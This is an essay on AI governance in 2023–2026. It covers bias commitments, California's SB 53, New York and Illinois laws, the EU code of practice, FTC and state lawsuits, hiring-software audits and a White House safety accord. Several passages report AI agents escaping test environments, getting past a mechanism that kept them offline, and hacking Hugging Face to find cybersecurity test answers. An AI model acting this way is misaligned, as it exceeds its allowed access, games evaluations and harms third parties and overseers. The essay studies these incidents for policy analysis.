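Safety frameworks give even less attention to bias. According to Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, most contain nothing that would trigger safeguards if a model discriminated by race, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do. Silva also used language models to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, but a paper mainly about racial bias would rarely have counted as safety, because each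 paper went into a single category and the instructions assigned research on discrimination to ethics. Developers can also reply that they deal with bias elsewhere, as Anthropic said in its first policy. The decline in attention is clearer in the companies' public reporting. Google's yearly responsibility report (2026) focused particularly on agents and on risks from the most advanced models.

### The case for the new meaning, and two ways to weaken a promise

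The best argument for counting political slant as bias is that it fits the old definition. A chatbot that treats conservatives' requests worse than liberals' treats groups of people differently, and Google's 2018 list included political belief. Hundreds of millions of people now ask chatbots about public affairs, a use that face classifiers never had. The Gemini images also showed that a developer can cause errors by correcting for race and gender without regard to the facts.

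The objection is that the order replaces the older concern and lets the government decide what counts as neutral. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that the order would push companies to abandon efforts to reduce bias, making their models less accurate. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid any correction that an official might call ideological. The harms also differ. A voter misled by a slanted answer about taxes can check other sources, but a job applicant rejected by a biased system may never learn why.

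A company that withdraws a promise usually leaves evidence. Anyone can compare Google's old and new principles, and Anthropic keeps every version of its policy online with a list of changes. If companies had to give notice or get an outsider's consent before weakening a commitment, people could at least object in time.

Such a rule would not catch a company that changes what a promise means without editing the text. Google's promise to avoid "unfair bias" survived the 2025 revision, and *Google AI Principles*, a record kept by the outside tracker ConductAtlas, shows it still in place in September 2026. Google could honour it by measuring error rates for darker-skinned women, or by comparing answers about Democratic and Republican health policy, without changing the wording. To prevent this, someone outside the company would have to set the measure, as American regulators did for hiring with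 the four-fifths rule. Even then, a new government can change the meaning. The definition of neutrality in the federal purchasing rules, for example, comes from an executive order, which a later president can revoke.

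## Laws that made some promises binding, 2023–2026

Google and Anthropic could withdraw their promises because no law required the companies to keep them. By the end of 2026, some promises had legal force. California required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union let developers comply with its AI Act by following a code they had helped to write. American officials could sue a company for making false claims about its precautions. These rules mostly concerned catastrophic risks and misuse. Laws against bias had less effect. New York City hardly enforced its law on hiring software, the EU postponed its main requirements on bias until at least December 2027, and Colorado replaced its law before the original took effect.

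### California's order to publish a policy and follow it

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to hire outside auditors. A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Anthropic supported it, and several trade associations opposed it or demanded changes, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed.

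SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this means five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Each of them must

1. publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what safeguards it uses and how it protects its model weights;
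2. follow that framework;
3. publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played;
4. report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; and
5. give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish them for using it.

The duty to follow the framework makes a voluntary policy binding. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis, and only the state's attorney general can seek the fine. But the law sets no particular safety standard, so the company still decides which risks are too high. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation is similar, except that they wanted a public agency to approve each company's rules first.

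A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 binds a company only to its current framework, even if an earlier one was stronger, so it would not have prevented a change like Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

The fine is small for companies of this size. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity may matter more to these companies, and breaking the law probably attracts more of it than breaking a promise.

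In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. It promised to assess each new model for four risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the documents for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report the group's conclusion that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

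OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the new document explained how its practices fit legal requirements. That may be a good answer for cyberattacks, where the company gave Astra its highest risk rating, but it is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project points out the older policy does not assess. If the group is right and each release counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $3 million. The same omission would have had no legal consequences under the Seoul commitments.

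### The July 2026 hack and the limits of SB 53

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the website where developers share models. About 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents got into five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

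California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report this attack under SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the risk of catastrophe rises materially. An attack that injured nobody could therefore be a serious warning and still fall outside the definition.

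This is a problem for the best argument in the law's favour. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and the state checks their claims, which is meant to produce evidence for later laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory disclosure the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a law designed to collect evidence needs a low threshold for reporting, because near misses are more common than disasters and do less harm. Aviation regulators have collected reports of near misses for decades.

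The public will also see little of what companies do report. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records act, according to CalMatters' digest of the law. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised summaries, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Nobody will be able to use a records request to check a developer's account of an incident, as ProPublica did to check COMPAS, though there are good reasons to keep the details of a security flaw secret.

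OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models still in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The requirement would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It is also a good example of the moderate regulation Ochigame described, because it would require better monitoring but would not stop OpenAI from building or selling any model.

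Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI systems, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*.

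### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed it in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

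The final RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and model reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It differs more in how the state will supervise companies. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million. New York is also setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could matter more than the larger fines, because responsive regulation depends on a regulator dealing with the same companies repeatedly.

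After California and New York, Illinois passed a third law in 2026, which added mandatory independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the other two states do not require them. Auditors could detect when a company publishes a good framework but ignores it, which the public cannot do. But if auditors confirm only that a company has procedures, the audits could achieve as little as certification did under Responsible Care.

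The three laws share most of their definitions and duties, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. They concentrate on the most severe harms, and none requires a developer to test whether its models treat people differently by race or sex.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply a year later, are an example of co-regulation. Every provider must document its model, explain it to the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the model from theft and report serious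 incidents.

The Act does not explain how to assess a systemic risk, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, commented on it. The experts published three drafts before the Commission released the final code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter sets out a procedure for the duty that the Act states only briefly. A developer writes a framework, sets the level of risk it will accept, tests the model, reports the results to the Commission's AI Office before release, and keeps watching for problems afterwards. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

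Much of this comes from the voluntary frameworks of 2023 and 2024. The code requires every signatory with a model in the most powerful class to assess the same four risks that appear in OpenAI's framework for California. An early draft also listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk to assess. The final code drops it from the compulsory list, so developers need to consider it only if their own analysis identifies it as a systemic risk.

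A developer can choose whether to sign the code, but it cannot choose whether the Act applies.

| Developer | Position on the code in August 2025 | How it shows that it complies with the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others | Signed all three chapters | By following the code |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security | By following that chapter, and by its own means on transparency and copyright |
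| Meta | Refused to sign | By its own means |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI praised the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach. Signing was voluntary, so neither company broke a rule by refusing. However, the Commission warned that developers who did not sign would have to explain their methods in more detail and could expect more requests for information.

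Mistral never published the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit, and faced no consequences. Because it signed the European code, it now has a legal duty to give the AI Office a framework for any model in the most powerful class, although it may not have to publish the full text.

For the first year the Commission could not penalise anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, hundreds of times California's limit for a single violation.

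The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The outcome is uncertain because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the EU's law has much the same gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed in California's.

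### Punishing a false promise as deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on a company's promises without an AI law, because its founding statute has banned unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. To prove deception, the agency must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decisions. It does not have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone.

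In December 2024, the FTC applied this to a promise about bias. IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, had advertised that its product had "zero gender or racial bias" and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and altered copies of those images, and that the software's error rates in NIST tests differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed not to misrepresent how its software performs for different groups, and to make claims about this only if competent tests support them.

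IntelliVision paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first deception of this kind. A company that breaks its settlement can be fined more than $50,000 for each violation. IntelliVision could comply with its settlement by deleting the claim, since the settlement does not require it to make its software fairer.

Deception law works best against specific promises. A claim of "zero bias" is easy to disprove, but Google's promise to "avoid unfair bias" leaves the company to decide which biases are unfair, so a court would struggle to call it false. A developer that follows its lawyers' advice may publish fewer commitments, make them vaguer or label them as goals. The AI laws in California and the EU counter this problem by requiring companies to publish something.

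The FTC can also act against unfair practices when a company has made no promises. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security in its shops. Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. To prove unfairness, the agency must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that customers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. This is harder than showing that an advertisement made a false claim.

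In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency sought documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The agency had not accused either company of breaking the law.

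The FTC, unlike outside auditors, can demand an explanation and seek consequences, but how it uses these powers depends on who runs it. In December 2025 its new leadership cancelled an order their predecessors had imposed on Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, partly because they thought the order burdened innovation.

States have similar laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. OpenAI's own assurances are central to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it did not follow its internal policies, missed signs that agents had escaped, and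 learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told investigators there had been more than 80. Before the lawsuit, it had announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The complaint's allegations remain unproved, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. The figure became public only because a state official could issue a subpoena, since OpenAI's voluntary reporting would not have shown how many incidents it had left out.

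The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 100,000 misled customers, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant. A general law against misleading the public could cost OpenAI far more than a few violations of the law written for frontier developers. Bonta also wants court orders requiring the company to change its practices, and a judge could punish it for ignoring them.

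### Federal pressure without a statute

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also control a model's release without passing a law. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that it did not require developers to obtain a licence.

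On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing in practice, whatever the order's wording.

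People who worry about dangerous models may welcome this. The government took days to obtain a power that Congress had debated for years, and Anthropic's case gave every other developer a reason to cooperate. McEntaggart and colleagues found that the threat of legislation can make voluntary schemes work better, and a threat to withdraw a product is much more immediate than a threat to legislate.

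But nobody outside the government knows what a developer must show to get a model approved. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. SB 53 at least specifies what a company must publish, and a company can contest a penalty in court. Developers are more accountable to the government than they were, but officials do not have to explain their decisions to anyone outside it, so they could treat two similar models differently for political or commercial reasons without the public knowing.

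### New York City's law on hiring software

Complaints about bias started most of this history, so laws about bias are a good test of whether binding rules are enough. In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, the first American law requiring bias audits of hiring software, and it began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance.

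Local Law 144 requires the auditor to calculate the selection-rate ratio for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. Unlike most corporate principles, the law prescribes the measure and covers the combinations that Gender Shades showed to be important. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied, though rejected applicants can use that ratio as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

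Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked how employers responded. They had 155 student investigators look at the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had published an audit, and 13 (3.3%) had posted the notice for applicants.

An employer without a published audit may not have broken the law. It may not use such software at all, or its software may fall outside the city's definition, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if its score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside other information can decide that the law does not apply to it, and does not have to tell anyone.

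If 40 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 audits would mean that 45% complied. If 300 did, the figure would be 6%. Nobody knows the true rate, because the law does not require employers to declare whether they use a tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an employer with no published audit may have broken the law or may have lawfully decided not to publish one, and outsiders cannot tell which.

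Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Most hiring software may meet that threshold, but the published audits may also be unusually favourable, because employers with poor results had a strong reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law did not cover it.

The city could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software complaints, and helpline staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

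Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, with a fine of up to $500 for the first and $1,500 for each later one, so 250 working days of use could lead to fines of about $374,000. But if the employer had a 1% chance of being caught, the expected cost would be $3,740, which may be less than the price of an audit. Relying on complaints is also especially unsuitable here, because applicants who never receive a notice don't know they have anything to complain about.

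### Delay in Europe and replacement in Colorado

The AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems address bias much more directly than its rules on general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit, education and policing. Developers will have to examine their data for biases likely to cause discrimination, test accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. These requirements were to apply to most such systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

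One practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, and enforcing a duty before anyone has explained how to meet it is hard on small firms. But on the day the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models, job applicants and borrowers in Europe began a further 16-month wait for the protections meant for them. They still have the EU's older laws on discrimination and data protection, which Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded in 2018 could help against biased algorithms if governments enforced them effectively.

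Colorado passed the broadest American law on AI discrimination in May 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Companies would have had to assess these systems' effects every year. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts the law with California's SB 53, which regulates frontier models instead of the uses that affect people's opportunities.

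Businesses objected to the cost and vagueness of the Colorado law, and Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. The legislature delayed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision, explain an unfavourable result and offer a human review. The new law drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirement to carry out yearly assessments. It may help a rejected applicant find out what happened, but it gives companies less reason to look for bias before anyone complains.

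Ordinary discrimination law still applies to software in the United States, but federal enforcement has weakened there too. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking procedure puts one group at a disadvantage without a good business reason. Biased software usually discriminates in this way, and the four-fifths rule is meant to detect it. Private lawsuits remain possible, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed job applicants over 40 to bring a collective case against Workday, whose software screens applications for thousands of employers. The applicants allege that its recommendations discriminate by age, which Workday denies. If the case goes ahead, they can demand internal evidence about how the software works, which Local Law 144 has never given applicants the right to see.

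## The White House accord and the regulation debate of late 2026

Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI when President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a safety agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards, and Trump called the promises "morally binding". The agreement is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though some accounts call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). By early December, OpenAI's leaders had proposed stricter limits than the accord contains, and members of Congress had drafted bills that would let the government block a model.

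### The four commitments

Much of the text came from the industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the text to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, adds that Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson there. Zuckerberg then sent a draft to other executives, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the White House lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed it.

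According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
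2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Large American companies have these four layers for their financial accounts. After the Enron scandal, a 2002 law made most of them compulsory for listed companies, set up a public body to inspect the auditors, and made it a crime punishable by prison for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. Financial auditors also work from detailed accounting standards that the company did not write. The AI accord has the four layers but lacks the legal compulsion, public inspection, criminal penalties and outside standards that give them force in accounting.

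Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories already followed several of the practices, and that these sometimes fail. For instance, the OpenAI model behind the July attack on Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. Any improvement from the accord will probably come from the people who check the controls.

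Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. The accord relies on outside auditors, but Trump told reporters that the complexity of frontier models makes it very hard to have somebody come in and examine them. He praised the companies' "self-policing", and the same day promised never to "stifle" the technology, although his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

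### The deadlines, and what they leave open

The White House published the accord's first timetable on 3 December, after the six companies met the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which has no statutory authority, as Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

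| Promised step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent directors to check compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The pledges are voluntary, though some press coverage called these deadlines binding, and nobody has announced a penalty for missing one. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a board committee could hold its January meeting without an audit to discuss. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

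The standards used in an audit will largely determine how useful it is. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, but reports on it mention no threshold for any of them. Two companies could, for example, both test how often their agents escape from a test environment, but each write its own standard.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Its standard: escapes allowed per 1,000 runs | 1 | 10 |
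| Escapes found per 1,000 runs | 2 | 8 |
| Audit result | Fail | Pass |

B passes and A fails, even though B's agents escape four times as often as A's. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. This could solve the problem if they agree on strict standards, but they could also settle on what the least careful company already does.

A board committee has more power than most of the ethics boards of the 2010s, since directors can dismiss a chief executive. But it is less independent when the chief executive controls enough votes to remove them, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, where he holds a majority.

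The dates may give the accord a little legal force. Whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December is a simple question of fact, unlike whether it avoided "unfair bias". If a company falsely claimed to have hired one, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could sue it for deception. A company that openly missed the deadline would be much harder to sue.

### Comparison with the 2023 pledges

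Five of the six companies, all but xAI, had also signed the White House commitments of 2023. The new accord is narrower but focuses more on checking. The right-hand column is based on published accounts of the accord.

| Subject | White House commitments, 2023 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | Six, without Microsoft, Amazon and nine other earlier signatories |
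| Testing | Staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour | Internal controls monitor models in training and in use |
| Checks on the company | None | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| Sharing information | With governments and each other | Regular meetings between the companies to set standards |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights | No clause reported |
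| Flaws found by outsiders | Reward people who report them | No clause reported |
| AI-generated sound and images | Develop watermarks or similar tools | No clause reported |
| Public reports | One for each major new model | No clause reported |
| Bias and discrimination | Mentioned in three of the eight promises | No clause reported |
| Useful applications | Build AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer | No clause reported |
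| Future law | A first step towards binding obligations | "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" |

The checks improve on the 2023 pledges, which researchers had to score by searching company websites for evidence because nobody had the job of collecting it. An auditor with access to a company's systems could find out whether it protects its model weights, although the accord apparently does not require auditors to look at that. The reports also do not mention any duty to publish the audits, so boards could learn more while the public knows less than it did under the older pledges.

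The voluntary accord also covers models during training, which addresses a gap in California's binding frontier AI law. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, and the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

The accord continues the narrowing on bias that began with the Seoul commitments in 2024. The 2023 pledges had companies test for bias and discuss it in public reports, but a company could satisfy all four of the accord's commitments without looking for it. Each company can decide for itself whether a model that discriminates is failing to behave as its developers intend, and so whether the controls should catch it.

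### The Dumfries House Principles

Fairness did appear in another set of promises that developers signed in early December. King Charles III had invited them and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the resulting ten principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which had stayed out of the White House accord, among the signatories.

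The developers promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that remain under human control. The principles also cover prudence, fairness, human dignity and protection of the environment. Including dignity is fairly unusual, since few of the documents Jobin and colleagues collected in 2019 mentioned it, while most mentioned fairness.

LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed them and warned against building AI as an "unaccountable" entity to which people might cede control. Accountability in this sense means human control over a machine, which is separate from whether the developer answers to anyone outside the company. No one has announced an auditor, a deadline or a complaints procedure for the principles. The developers have agreed to audits of their security controls, but their latest promise of fairness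 has no outside check.

### Who should check the companies

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation against the freedom needed for innovation, including better ways of making models safe (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

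The accord also has the advantage of speed. Six competitors accepted outside audits within about a week of Zuckerberg's first idea, whereas California and New York had spent years on frontier AI laws that still do not require such audits. The companies promised to carry out the four commitments whether or not a law follows.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The example of the two audits shows that he is right about the accord's present text. His objection would be weaker if the companies published common standards that an outsider could compare with the audit results.

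Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, goes further and argues that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm, because the public bears the costs of the developers' unsafe decisions. Liability would make the company that caused those costs pay them. In the two-firm game, a firm that skipped testing would pay for the other firm's loss as well as its own, so testing would become the cheaper choice.

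Liability has weaknesses too. The injured person has to know which company caused the harm and prove it, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. It is also unclear how existing law applies when an AI agent acts without instructions. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. A class action over the Hugging Face attack may provide an early answer, because the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI.

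The internal teams due by 31 December need staff willing to object and managers who listen. Duball, citing the New York Times, writes that OpenAI employees raised security concerns months before the attack and that executives had pressed for faster testing. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

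The researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, seemed to share much of Coxon's fear. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026).

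On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Their departure would deprive the companies of scarce skills and alert the public, but it would also remove the people most likely to make the accord's internal checks work. Many employees have tried to apply pressure without leaving. By 28 July, 1,134 of them had signed a public statement called Pacing the Frontier, 267 (nearly a quarter) anonymously, according to a copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*.

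### Slowing down together

Anthropic argued in February that a developer that pauses alone will hand the lead to less careful ones. On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers slow down together by agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raising each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

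OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested setting the limits in terms of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice between eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The companies might agree, for example, that none of them will go below 6 until it has shown that its safeguards could handle such a model.

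Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected companies to respond to it by using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This could make a model much better at hacking, for example, without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

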